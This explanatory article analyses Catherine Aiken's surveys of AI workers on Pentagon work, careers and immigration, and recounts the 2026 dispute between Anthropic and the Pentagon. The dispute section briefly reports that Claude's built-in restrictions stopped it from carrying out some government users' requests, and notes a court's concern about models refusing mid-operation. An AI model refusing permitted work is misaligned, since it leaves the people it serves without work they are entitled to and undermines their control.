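# Catherine Aiken's surveys of AI professionals on defense work, careers and ethics

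## Catherine Aiken, CSET and the dispute over military work in AI

Catherine Aiken is a political scientist who directs data science and research at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. In 2019 and 2020 she led surveys of people who build artificial intelligence in the United States. She and her colleagues asked them whether they would work on projects for the Defense Department (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War), what they look for in a job and whether they plan to stay in the country. People in Washington and Silicon Valley were arguing about AI professionals' willingness to do defense work with very little data. Aiken later ran an experiment on whether ordinary people can sort AI systems into categories that might be useful to policymakers.

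### From fringe parties to AI workers

Aiken studied fringe political movements before she turned to AI. She finished her doctorate at the University of Maryland in May 2019 with a dissertation on such movements in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and on what moves individuals to join them. Her university profile, *Aiken, Catherine Kane*, also lists a course she taught on qualitative methods in terrorism research. Researchers who study small political movements have to find people who appear on no convenient list and get them to explain themselves, and those who survey AI workers face much the same problem.

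CSET hired Aiken as its survey specialist, and in that role she designed and led all of the center's survey research, according to her CSET staff page, *Catherine Aiken*. By January 2022, CSET listed her as director of data science and research. Ronnie Kinoshita, another former survey specialist, is now her deputy, according to CSET's *Ronnie Kinoshita*.

Like Aiken, the center was new to the field. Georgetown launched it in early 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that filed the award under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Open Philanthropy later added $8 million, and CSET announced in August 2021 that its funding had passed $100 million over five years. EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging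 Technology* gives the same figure. Helen Toner is now executive director, according to CSET's *Our Team*. From the start, the center planned to give nonpartisan technical advice to "the government, key media outlets, and other stakeholders", in the words of Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. An engineer with strong views about the military might well have noticed that the survey came from CSET.

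Aiken's studies of AI workers and of AI classification, in order of date, are these:

- Aiken, James Dunham and Remco Zwetsloot, *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (June 2020), on what recent AI PhDs want from an employer.
- Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (September 2020), on whether the same PhDs came from abroad and mean to stay.
- Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, on AI professionals' views of defense work.
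- Aiken, *Classifying AI Systems* (November 2021), on how consistently people can apply competing frameworks for describing AI systems.
- Micah Musser, Rebecca Gelles, Kinoshita, Aiken and Andrew Lohn, *“The Main Resource is the Human”* (April 2023), on how much AI researchers need computing power compared with talent.

The title of the defense study comes from two respondents. One gave "cool projects" as the best reason to take a Defense Department contract, and the other cited the "war machine" as the best reason to refuse one.

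Few researchers had asked AI workers questions like these. According to the literature review in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), most earlier surveys of the field asked for forecasts, such as when machines would outperform people at nearly every task. Aiken and her colleagues instead asked people about their own choices, which is closer to what employers and immigration officials need to know.

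As director, Aiken testified before the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the president, on how to tell whether the United States is making progress in AI. In *Catherine Aiken’s Testimony Before the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, she said that analysts count papers, citations, benchmark scores, patents and investment, and that people now treat these counts as progress itself, though they mark only stages on the way to it. It matters more to the country whether research leads to prosperity, security and public benefits, but the usual counts don't track what happens after research is published or patented.

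Aiken complained that federal agencies, companies and research teams share no standard definition of AI, so even counting federal AI grants requires a special method. She also complained that no central repository holds the grant data, and so asked agencies to publish it on a dashboard. She suggested measuring several things after a paper appears: activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, reports of AI incidents, surveys of which organizations have adopted AI, the number of audits in use, and the "career preferences and pathways" of AI talent. Her 2019 survey had measured the last of these.

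Yet most of her later work has relied on publication data rather than surveys. With Steph Batalis and Dunham she studied how biotechnology researchers use AI by searching CSET's merged collection of academic literature, and she worked on methods for sorting scientific papers by topic. A database of papers covers millions of authors without requiring any of them to respond to a survey. But it cannot show whether they would turn down a military contract, a question of wide interest in 2018.

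### Maven, JEDI and two readings of the protests

In 2017 the Defense Department set up Project Maven, a pilot program to develop computer vision that could detect and classify objects. Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. The next year thousands of Google employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war," and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract or support the use of AI in weapons.

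Microsoft, by contrast, went ahead with military work despite a similar protest. In 2018 it announced a bid for JEDI, the department's large cloud computing project, and some employees called on it to withdraw. Its president, Brad Smith, said that the people who defend the country deserve support and that a company that takes part can influence how the military uses new technology. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019.

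One reading of these protests was that a deep rift had opened between the military and the technology industry as a whole, including people who had not signed anything. Aiken and colleagues collected examples of this view, including a press report that called the rift "real, deep, and a long time coming." People who saw a rift disagreed about whether it was bad. Jeff Bezos, then running Amazon, thought the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Department of Defense. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI, opposed military uses of AI "very firmly", and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, praised Google for leaving Project Maven.

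The other view was that a few highly publicized cases had made ordinary cooperation look like a crisis. Captain Sean Heritage, who led Navy work at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Department's Silicon Valley outpost, called the dispute "really a non-story."

The research available in 2020 did not settle the dispute. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security and the Copia Institute had interviewed and surveyed a small number of professionals in technology and security, and found a strained, adversarial relationship between the two fields. A later survey of US technology workers found that a majority wanted companies to work with the government on military projects. An analysis of federal contracts from 2016 to 2020 found no systematic divide. The contract data are the weakest evidence of the three on this question, because a signed contract, such as Google's for Maven, shows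 what a company's managers decided, not necessarily what its employees thought.

When Aiken's team reported that more AI professionals felt positive or neutral about defense work than negative, the press took this as support for the skeptics. The headline of Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) added the fair qualification "with caveats".

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

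In February 2025, a little under seven years after making its promise, Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the new principles in a company blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security.

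In April 2026 Google announced a contract for classified military work, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). On May 1 the Defense Department named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, EconoTimes reported in *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft also signed. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"), a Chinese summary of a BBC investigation (Wang [王], 2026), the department may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." Unlike a flat ban, this wording permits autonomous weapons if the oversight is judged appropriate, which leaves the department room for interpretation.

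Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on the flat ban. It had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), and its terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department demanded to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After months of failed negotiation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws in March 2026 and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. President Trump banned its products across the government.

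Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports, and that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. The department was worried about control, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way overseas.

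The courts have split over the two designations. As Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them on August 27 as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views. Her ruling left the department free to buy from another company, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that the company's support for regulation played no part in the decision.

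Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law concerns suppliers who might sabotage or secretly manipulate a product, and that its history is about hostile states, not contractors that openly enforce their own terms. Her reading of the statute looks more natural, though the majority's concern about a model that refuses in the middle of an operation is legitimate whatever the statute covers. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably agree to it. By September, the department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

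Employees also took part in the dispute, though with less effect than in 2018. Workers at OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the appeals court supporting a competitor. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director left in June over the military contracts. Two DeepMind researchers left in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google appeared to have little knowledge of how the department was using its AI and no power to veto those uses. Sofia Liguori, who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, objected to Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries and urged colleagues in her resignation letter to "stay human". Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles, and that staff have safe channels for raising concerns and protection against retaliation.

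Liguori, by contrast, told the BBC that people at Google fear for their careers if they speak out, and that her own contract in principle forbade her to criticize the company for the rest of her life. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Google has since reversed its position on gagging former staff. If Liguori is right about the fear, public protest understates opposition to military work, but it could just as easily overstate it, since people who are content with their employer's military contracts rarely write open letters about them.

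### How a survey can count the quiet ones, and how it can fail

A survey reaches some of the people who would never sign a letter. Readers need four terms to judge how well it reaches them. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its nurses would accept night shifts.

The sampling frame is the list from which the hospital draws the people it invites. If that list is last year's payroll, the hospital will miss every nurse who has joined since, however carefully it picks names. Liguori lives in London, so a frame of AI workers in American cities would also miss her.

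A survey's response rate is the share of eligible people invited who answer. Aiken's team got a rate of 4 percent in the defense survey, or 40 replies for every 1,000 eligible people invited.

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. Suppose a hospital asks 1,000 nurses whether they would accept night shifts, and exactly half would. If 30 of the 500 willing nurses reply, but only 10 of the 500 unwilling ones, the hospital will conclude that 75 percent are willing, when the true figure is 50 percent. If 20 had replied from each group, the response rate would still have been 4 percent, but the result would have been right. A low response rate therefore leaves a lot of room for error but does not prove that a result is wrong, and the hospital cannot tell from the replies alone whether its result is biased.

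In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. For example, a hospital might ask half its nurses about working night shifts at normal pay and the other half about working them at double pay. Because the groups are random, a difference between their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the pay. This is true even if the nurses who reply aren't typical, although double pay may affect other nurses differently.

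## The 2020 survey on working with the Defense Department

### A sample drawn from LinkedIn

Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page took their sampling frame from LinkedIn. They looked for people who listed at least one of seven skills, such as machine learning, computer vision and neural networks, and picked the six American metropolitan areas with the most such people: San Francisco, New York, Seattle, Boston, Washington and Los Angeles. In each area they found the companies with the highest concentration of these employees, sorted the companies into three size brackets and chose employees at random. They got email addresses from online profiles and address-finding services.

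"AI professional" is a loose label here. When respondents could name up to three main activities, 60 percent chose engineering, 51 percent applied research and 48 percent data analysis. Some 62 percent worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees. The survey therefore reflects the views of engineers at large companies much more than those of the people who write the field's best-known papers.

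The team emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020, as many of them began working from home because of the pandemic, and 160 responded. To encourage responses, the team had cut the survey to five questions and made the other 20 optional. Only 42 percent of respondents, or about 67 people, finished the long version. The number of answers therefore varies widely by question. For example, 133 people said what would make them more willing to do defense work, but only 75 rated their trust in the military.

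The original report gives 160 responses and a response rate of 4 percent. In a later comparison with another survey, CSET cited that report but gave 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent, which would mean nearly 12,000 invitations. The original figures are the better ones to use because they come with a breakdown by city.

### More positive than negative, and many neutral

The central question was whether people felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department. Of the 140 who answered, 38 percent felt positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and less than a quarter negative. Aiken and colleagues described most AI professionals as "positive or neutral", which is accurate, but most were also neutral or negative. Someone who feels neutral about a military project might take it for the right salary or quietly ask for another assignment, and the answers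 don't distinguish between the two.

The result also combines answers to two different questions. In a pilot, 42 people said how they felt about "working on DOD contracts at a company" and chose from three answers. In the main survey, people said how they felt about an AI project funded by a department grant or contract, and chose from five answers, from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". The team counted "somewhat" and "extremely" together. People who lean slightly one way may well choose "neutral" from three answers but "somewhat positive" from five, so the size of the neutral group depends partly on how many people answered each version. A grant also differs from a company's military contract. (The counts given for the two versions, 42 and 90, add up to 132, not 140.) These problems make the exact percentages less reliable than they look, but they would not turn a mostly positive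 group into a hostile one.

CSET later stressed that only 7 percent felt extremely negative. Only the five-point version offered that answer, so the 7 percent is probably about six people out of 90.

### Doing good, doing harm

Before showing respondents any list of reasons, the team asked them to write the most convincing reason for working on a Defense Department AI contract and the most convincing reason against it. About 65 percent mentioned doing good, most often for their country, as a reason to do the work. Harm was the most common reason against, mentioned by 59 percent. Some meant killing in general, while others named autonomous weapons, mass surveillance or weak safety protocols. Limits on research, such as restrictions on publishing, were the second most common reason against. Seven people wrote that there was no convincing reason to refuse.

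The order changed when people chose from a list. Interesting problems became the most popular benefit, followed by access to unique resources, while just under half chose civic duty. Aiken told Axios that the biggest draw was "doing cutting-edge research on complex problems", which matches the list but not the free answers. Aiken and colleagues suggest that their list may have left out some ways of doing good, or that people may think of doing good first but find the research more attractive once reminded of it. A third possibility is that people like to give noble reasons when they write their own answers.

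Discomfort with how the Defense Department would use the work was also the top downside on the list. People who felt negative about defense work overwhelmingly chose it, while those who felt positive worried more about security clearances and under-resourced projects.

The two groups also differed in what might make them more willing to work with the department. Of the 33 people with negative views, 45 percent said administrative or non-combat work would, compared with 25 percent of the 53 with positive views. Forty percent of the positive group said the same of growing foreign threats, compared with only 9 percent of the negative group.

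In February 2020, shortly before the survey, the department adopted five ethical principles for AI. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran its Joint AI Center, suggested that Project Maven might have gone differently if the principles had existed three years earlier. The survey gives this idea little support. Two thirds of the respondents were not at all familiar with the principles. After the team gave them a link, more than half of the 72 who answered said the principles did not change their willingness to work with the department. Nearly all the others said they were more willing, but this is a small gain, and a survey answer did not commit them to anything.

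Only a minority of respondents trusted the US military to develop AI in the public interest, while more than three quarters trusted their employer to do so and a similar share trusted universities. In a 2018 survey, by contrast, the American public had ranked the military second only to university researchers. Most respondents rated the Navy favorably, and most also liked DARPA, the department's research agency, which suggests that their distrust did not come from a general dislike of the armed forces.

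Almost all respondents agreed that they regularly think about the consequences of the technology they work on. But only 17 percent said they always know who funds their projects, so some may have thought hard about military work without knowing whether they were doing any.

### Five contracts

The survey experiment came closer to an actual decision by having each respondent read about one of five hypothetical contracts that their employer was considering bidding on. Two of the contracts used machine learning to help predict extreme weather, one for disaster relief in the United States and one for global relief with allies. Two others used it to make soldiers more effective through augmented reality headsets, one for US combat efforts and one with allies. The fifth was for the department's back-office operations.

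Aiken and colleagues published percentages for each contract, and we can infer the counts from them. The intervals below show how much each result could vary by chance depending on who was selected. They use Wilson's method, which suits small groups.

| Contract | People asked | Willing | Inferred count | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disaster relief | 21 | 86% | 18 | about 65–95% |
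| Global disaster relief | 26 | 81% | 21 | about 62–91% |
| US battlefield | 19 | 42% | 8 | about 23–64% |

Across all five contracts, 64 percent of respondents were willing. Based on that figure, slightly more than half of the 52 people who read about the global battlefield or back-office contract were willing.

The battlefield interval is so wide that the true share could be anywhere from under a quarter to close to two thirds. The evidence for a difference between relief and combat is stronger. Average willingness was 0.9 points higher on the answer scale for the two relief contracts combined than for the two battlefield ones, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. Nonresponse bias can't explain the gap because the team assigned the contracts at random.

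The cause of the gap is less clear. The relief and battlefield contracts differ in the work itself as well as in purpose, and some engineers may prefer working on weather models to working on headsets. People were also less willing to work on the back-office contract than on the relief contract, even though neither involves combat. This supports the idea that purpose matters in more than one way, but people may also have found office software dull.

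Working with allies made no significant difference, but this finding is weak because each group had only about 20 people. It also seems to conflict with the most common answer about what would make people more willing, which was "global benefit". The team argues convincingly that people were probably responding to humanitarian relief, which the option gave as its example, rather than to the global part.

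The team also asked what people would do if their employer did bid. Across all five contracts, 36 percent said they would express interest in joining the project, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid working on it. Expressing interest was the most common response to the relief contracts, and avoiding the work was the most common response to the battlefield ones. Very few people said they would resign or publicly protest or speak out against the bid.

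For the battlefield and back-office contracts, most of the actions people chose were against the bid. This tally exaggerates the opposition, because the list offered seven ways to object and only two to show support, and a person who objected could pick several.

None of the five contracts involved autonomous weapons. The team asked people whether they were familiar with the international debate about such weapons, but not whether they would build them. A soldier using an augmented reality headset still decides when to fire, so the 42 percent doesn't measure willingness to work on a system that selects and attacks targets by itself. This is the survey's most important omission, because autonomous weapons are the use of AI that people in the field object to most.

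### Does the survey refute the rift?

Aiken and colleagues write that their findings "call into question the narrative of widespread unwillingness" to work with the department. How strongly the findings support that conclusion depends on the views of the 96 percent of people who did not respond.

Sampling error is the smaller problem. If the 140 people who answered were a random sample of those invited, the margin of error on the 38 percent figure would be about 8 points (1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 140)), and the true figure would probably lie between 30 and 46 percent.

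The 140 respondents chose to take part, and about 53 of them felt positive about working with the Defense Department. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 1 percent, if none of the other 3,860 or so felt positive, to about 98 percent, if all of them did.

How far the survey's results can be trusted depends on how much people's views affected whether they answered. More respondents felt positive than negative, by 53 to 33. That lead could disappear among AI professionals as a whole if people with positive views were a little over 1.6 times as likely to answer as people with negative views, for example if 5 percent of the first group answered and 3 percent of the second. For a majority of AI professionals to feel negative, everyone else would have to be more than three times as likely to answer as people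 with negative views. For 90 percent to feel negative, they would have to be about 29 times as likely. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the industry is not united in refusal, but poor evidence about which side is larger.

To address the worry about nonresponse, the team pointed out that leaving the words "defense" and "security" out of an invitation hardly changed the response rate. People who declined gave varied reasons, such as having no time or no opinions on the topic. The respondents were also similar to the full group of invitees in city and company size.

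These checks are reasonable but provide only a little reassurance. Each of these pilot rounds went to 300 people, so a response rate of 3 or 4 percent means about 9 to 12 replies, too few to reveal a moderate difference. Two invitations can also draw the same number of replies from different kinds of people. The team found that opinions did not differ significantly between the coasts or between larger and smaller employers, so a sample that matches on city and company size can still badly misrepresent opinions.

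The traits associated with positive views were experience with department-funded work, familiarity with the department and trust in government. The team had no figures for how common these traits are among AI professionals in general. Among respondents, 31 percent trusted the government to do what is right most or all of the time, compared with 17 percent of Americans in a 2019 poll. If the respondents are also more trusting than other AI professionals, the survey overstates support for defense work. The team acknowledged the risk of nonresponse bias and called the study "a first step".

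Aiken and colleagues also contradict themselves about people who know less about the department. In their findings, they report that these people "tended to be neutral", but in their conclusion they describe them as tending "to be more negative". The difference matters for outreach, because people who are neutral, unlike those who are negative, may have no settled opinion. The findings section is closer to the data and deserves more weight. Even so, teaching engineers about the department wouldn't necessarily win them over, because people who dislike military work avoid employers that do it and so never become familiar with it.

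Journalists mostly repeated the headline numbers. Axios did not mention the response rate and called the respondents "artificial intelligence experts", which overstates what a skill listed on LinkedIn shows. The technology outlet FedScoop was more careful. In an article that CSET highlighted, it said the low response rate left many questions unanswered, but still concluded that the results challenged the story of a rift.

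### What other technical workers said

Baobao Zhang and colleagues had asked about autonomous weapons directly in a survey for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In autumn 2019 they wrote to 3,030 researchers around the world with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 of them (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey. The team asked whether respondents would support or oppose researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies or military logistics, with each person seeing two of the three. About 58 percent strongly opposed work on the weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance and 6 percent for logistics.

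Of these researchers, 59 percent supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven and 9 percent opposed it. This fits poorly with the view that the protests were the work of a small, loud group. But the respondents were mostly academics, many of them outside the United States. It is also easier to approve of a company's decision than to refuse a project yourself.

Aiken and colleagues adapted their question about actions from Zhang and colleagues' survey, and the changes help explain a large gap between the results. Zhang and colleagues put the question only to people who opposed an application. Of those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization took it on, or 31 percent of all respondents. Aiken's team asked everyone, added two supportive actions to the list and described milder projects, and hardly anyone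 chose to resign. Respondents to both surveys were predicting their own behavior, and in 2019 they were in a strong position. Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs have since weakened technology workers' influence.

James Ryseff, who had commented on a draft of Aiken's questionnaire, led a larger survey at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. He and his colleagues surveyed software engineers and other technical staff at large technology companies and defense contractors, as well as graduates of leading computer science programs. They received 1,178 responses between December 2020 and April 2021 and published the results in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They asked how comfortable people were with military uses of AI that varied in destructiveness, distance from the battlefield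 and human oversight.

Most respondents were comfortable with many of the uses, including auditing financial transactions and helping in natural disasters. But 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. Its title states RAND's main conclusion.

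RAND's survey had seven times as many respondents as Aiken's but is no less prone to nonresponse bias. Its response rate was 1.1 percent, which implies more than 100,000 invitations. Ryseff told people in the invitation letter that the Defense Department was paying for the study and would have access to their responses. This disclosure probably put off some of the people who trust the department least.

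CSET argues that RAND's survey measured comfort, while its own measured behavior. The distinction is useful, but "behavior" is the wrong word for what people say they would do about a hypothetical contract. All three surveys find that support declines from broad acceptance of logistics or disaster relief to resistance as AI gets closer to killing. Aiken's experiment, which used random assignment, supports the first part of that decline. The overall level of support is much less certain because only a small minority of the people invited to each survey responded.

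No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have put these questions to a defined sample of AI workers. The largest recent survey of AI researchers, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), drew 4,260 responses in summer 2024, but its published summary includes no finding on military work. The team also asked what worried people most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3,718 answers fell into dozens of categories, none for weapons or military use, though one answer filed under "malicious use" mentioned armed forces. People whose greatest worry is something else may still object to building weapons, so these answers don't show that opposition has faded.

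The polls prompted by the dispute between Anthropic and the department surveyed other groups. SmarterX ran what it called an informal poll of 91 listeners to its AI podcast, and a clear majority sided with Anthropic. In February 2026 Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 percent wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with Democrats and Republicans equally in favor.

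## The survey of AI PhDs on careers and immigration

Shortly before the defense survey, Aiken and two CSET colleagues asked a more academic group what they wanted from an employer and whether they planned to stay in the United States. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), published in June, reported the answers about jobs. *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), published in September, reported the answers about immigration. Both briefs use the same survey of 254 people, so a finding that appears in both comes from a single set of answers.

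### Who was on the list

The team searched for dissertations containing any of 100 AI-related keywords at the 20 universities that U.S. News ranked highest for AI. They identified nearly 3,500 people this way, most of whom had graduated between 2014 and 2018. They found email addresses for 2,325 and wrote to them between November 2019 and January 2020. They received 254 complete responses, a response rate of 11 percent, nearly three times that of the defense survey.

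Academics were more likely to end up in the sample because universities publish staff email addresses and companies usually don't. They made up 54 percent of respondents, but in CSET's career data only 34 percent of comparable graduates worked in academia and 60 percent worked in the private sector. Respondents were most likely to consider a job in the sector where they already worked, so the survey probably overstates the appeal of academia and understates that of companies.

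A less visible gap in who was invited affects the immigration results. Of the people whose addresses the team could not find, 17 percent worked in China, compared with 1 percent of those whose addresses it found. If these shares hold for the whole list, about 200 graduates working in China were not invited and about 23 were. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese nationals are "somewhat underrepresented", but they call the sample representative by country of employment. That claim is doubtful for graduates who left the United States.

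### What AI PhDs want, and what government offers

Respondents rated the importance of nine job features. Between 64 and 70 percent called each of these four extremely important: room to grow, good colleagues and professional culture, freedom to pursue their own research, and interesting technical challenges. About half said the same of location, salary and social impact.

Each respondent then rated typical jobs in two of six sectors, which the team assigned at random, so about 100 people rated government jobs. Government jobs ranked last on growth, colleagues and research freedom. They did slightly better on pay, ranking above nonprofit jobs, and on access to computing power and data, ranking above jobs at nonprofits and small companies.

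Only 31 percent of respondents were at least somewhat likely to consider a government job, compared with 75 percent for academia and 68 percent for large companies. Among US citizens the government figure was 37 percent, Aiken told Federal News Network, which implies about 23 percent among everyone else. Zwetsloot argued in the same interview that 30 percent is probably plenty to fill many of the government's needs for PhDs. That is reasonable, since agencies need enough good candidates rather than a majority of the field, but people who are "somewhat likely" to consider a job may never apply for one.

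Only 19 percent of respondents had ever talked to anyone, such as a recruiter, about a government job, according to Zwetsloot. Most had heard from a company or a university. The survey can't show whether agencies would get more applicants by recruiting harder. Companies and universities have more jobs for AI PhDs, which would by itself produce both more recruiters and more interest. Recruiters also tend to approach people who already look interested, so even comparing individuals who were approached with those who weren't would mislead. To test whether recruiting works, an agency could contact a random half of a graduating class and later compare how many people from each half apply.

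Aiken and colleagues call the effect of more recruiting "unclear", but in the next sentence they write that interest in each sector "reflects variability in recruitment", which sounds like a causal claim.

Aiken suggested that agencies advertise the chance to do good, especially to US citizens, who cared about it more. Respondents' answers about past choices make this advice look less promising. When asked what had mattered most in choosing a job after the PhD, they gave social impact less weight than they did when describing an ideal job. Even among US citizens, only 42 percent put it among their top five considerations. Location mattered more in actual choices than in an ideal job. About half of all respondents called it extremely important in an ideal job, while 63 percent said it had been a top consideration in the job they chose.

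The format of the questions may explain part of the drop, because people could rate every feature of an ideal job highly but could pick only five reasons for a past decision. The format doesn't explain why location rose. An agency that advertises its mission but offers jobs in only one city may attract fewer recruits than it expects.

### Who stayed and why others left

Of the 254 respondents, 211 (83 percent) were working in the United States. Based on the counts in the two briefs, they included 135 of the 146 US citizens (92 percent) and 76 of the 108 noncitizens (70 percent). The noncitizen rate is the relevant one for immigration policy because noncitizens need permission to stay.

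Sixty percent of the 69 noncitizens in the United States who answered the question reported significant difficulties with the US immigration system, including high costs, long waits and hostile officials. Of those who had difficulties, 44 percent attributed them to visa problems for a spouse or other relative, and nearly four in five said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. Only about three of the 24 noncitizens in other countries reported significant difficulties with the immigration system there. The 60 percent figure excludes people who had already left the United States because of such difficulties.

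*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) found similar concern in the 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers that also asked about autonomous weapons. Of those living in the United States, 69 percent said that visa and immigration problems facing foreign researchers and students seriously impeded AI research there, compared with 44 percent in the United Kingdom and 29 percent in Canada. The question was about research in the country rather than the respondent's own experience, so the 69 percent is not directly comparable with the 60 percent.

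Aiken's team also asked the 43 respondents working abroad why they had left. In their own words, half gave family reasons, 35 percent mentioned attractive research opportunities abroad and 23 percent mentioned immigration. When they then rated a list of reasons, 60 percent called job opportunities abroad extremely relevant, 57 percent family obligations and 33 percent the US immigration system.

The group is so small that each person changes a percentage by more than two points. About 10 people wrote about immigration, so immigration trouble may have mattered to anywhere from 13 to 38 percent of those who left, a 95 percent interval calculated by the method used above for the five defense contracts. The interval accounts only for chance, and the graduates in China who received no invitation may have left for quite different reasons.

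Eleven of the 43 were US citizens and didn't need a visa. If everyone who called the immigration system extremely relevant was among the other 32, they made up about 44 percent of that group, compared with 33 percent of all 43.

Aiken and colleagues mistakenly write in their summary that 74 percent of noncitizens working in the United States plan to apply for permanent residency or citizenship. That figure covers only the 50 temporary residents. Of the 19 permanent residents, 44 percent planned to apply for citizenship, which makes the figure for both groups together about 65 percent. The error only slightly weakens the conclusion that most want to stay, because permanent residents can live and work in the country indefinitely, and those who don't want citizenship may have no plans to leave.

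Most respondents in the United States put the chance that they would move abroad within three years at 20 percent or less, but on average they gave a 40 percent chance of moving at some point in their careers. Of those asked about moving to China, 86 percent said they were not at all likely ever to do so. However, 71 percent of the 21 respondents born in China saw some likelihood of going back.

### Stay rates and visas since the survey

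*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger dataset to track where graduates go. It linked dissertations from 1980 to 2019 to the graduates' later publications and used the affiliations on those papers to identify who had moved abroad by 2024. About 10 percent of science and engineering PhDs had left the United States within five years and 25 percent within 15. For AI, the 15-year figure was between 20 and 30 percent.

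These rates include US citizens, so they are lower than the rate for foreign graduates alone. Shvadron and colleagues report that the share of all graduates who leave within five years is about a quarter of the share who are foreign, and the share who leave within 15 years is about half of it. If nearly all the graduates who leave are foreign, these fractions are also the rates at which foreign graduates leave. Aiken's survey is consistent with this, since 30 percent of its noncitizens were abroad and most respondents had graduated within the previous five or six years. The higher 15-year rate suggests that many who were still in the United States in 2019 will eventually leave.

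The newer data also confirm the gap in Aiken's list. About half of the recent graduates who left went to Asia, most often to China, while Aiken's respondents abroad worked mainly in the United Kingdom, Singapore, Germany and France. Shvadron and colleagues' charts also leave people out. They cover only people with at least five later publications, so they omit an engineer who joins a company and stops publishing.

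Shvadron and colleagues found that the rate at which scientists leave the United States had been broadly stable for decades, which counts against an exodus, at least through 2024. They also found that the country keeps some of the benefit when a scientist leaves. American patent holders account for about 70 percent of patent citations to work that emigrants published before leaving and 50 percent of those to work published afterward.

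The visa system that Aiken's respondents complained about had changed little by late 2025. Foreign graduates can usually work for up to three years under the Optional Practical Training program. After that, many need an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, and then a green card, which grants permanent residency. *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (Neufeld, 2025) reports that employers were registering for more than three times as many H-1Bs as were available, and that the government was awarding them at random. The government issued only 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, most to workers' spouses and children, and the backlog had passed one million.

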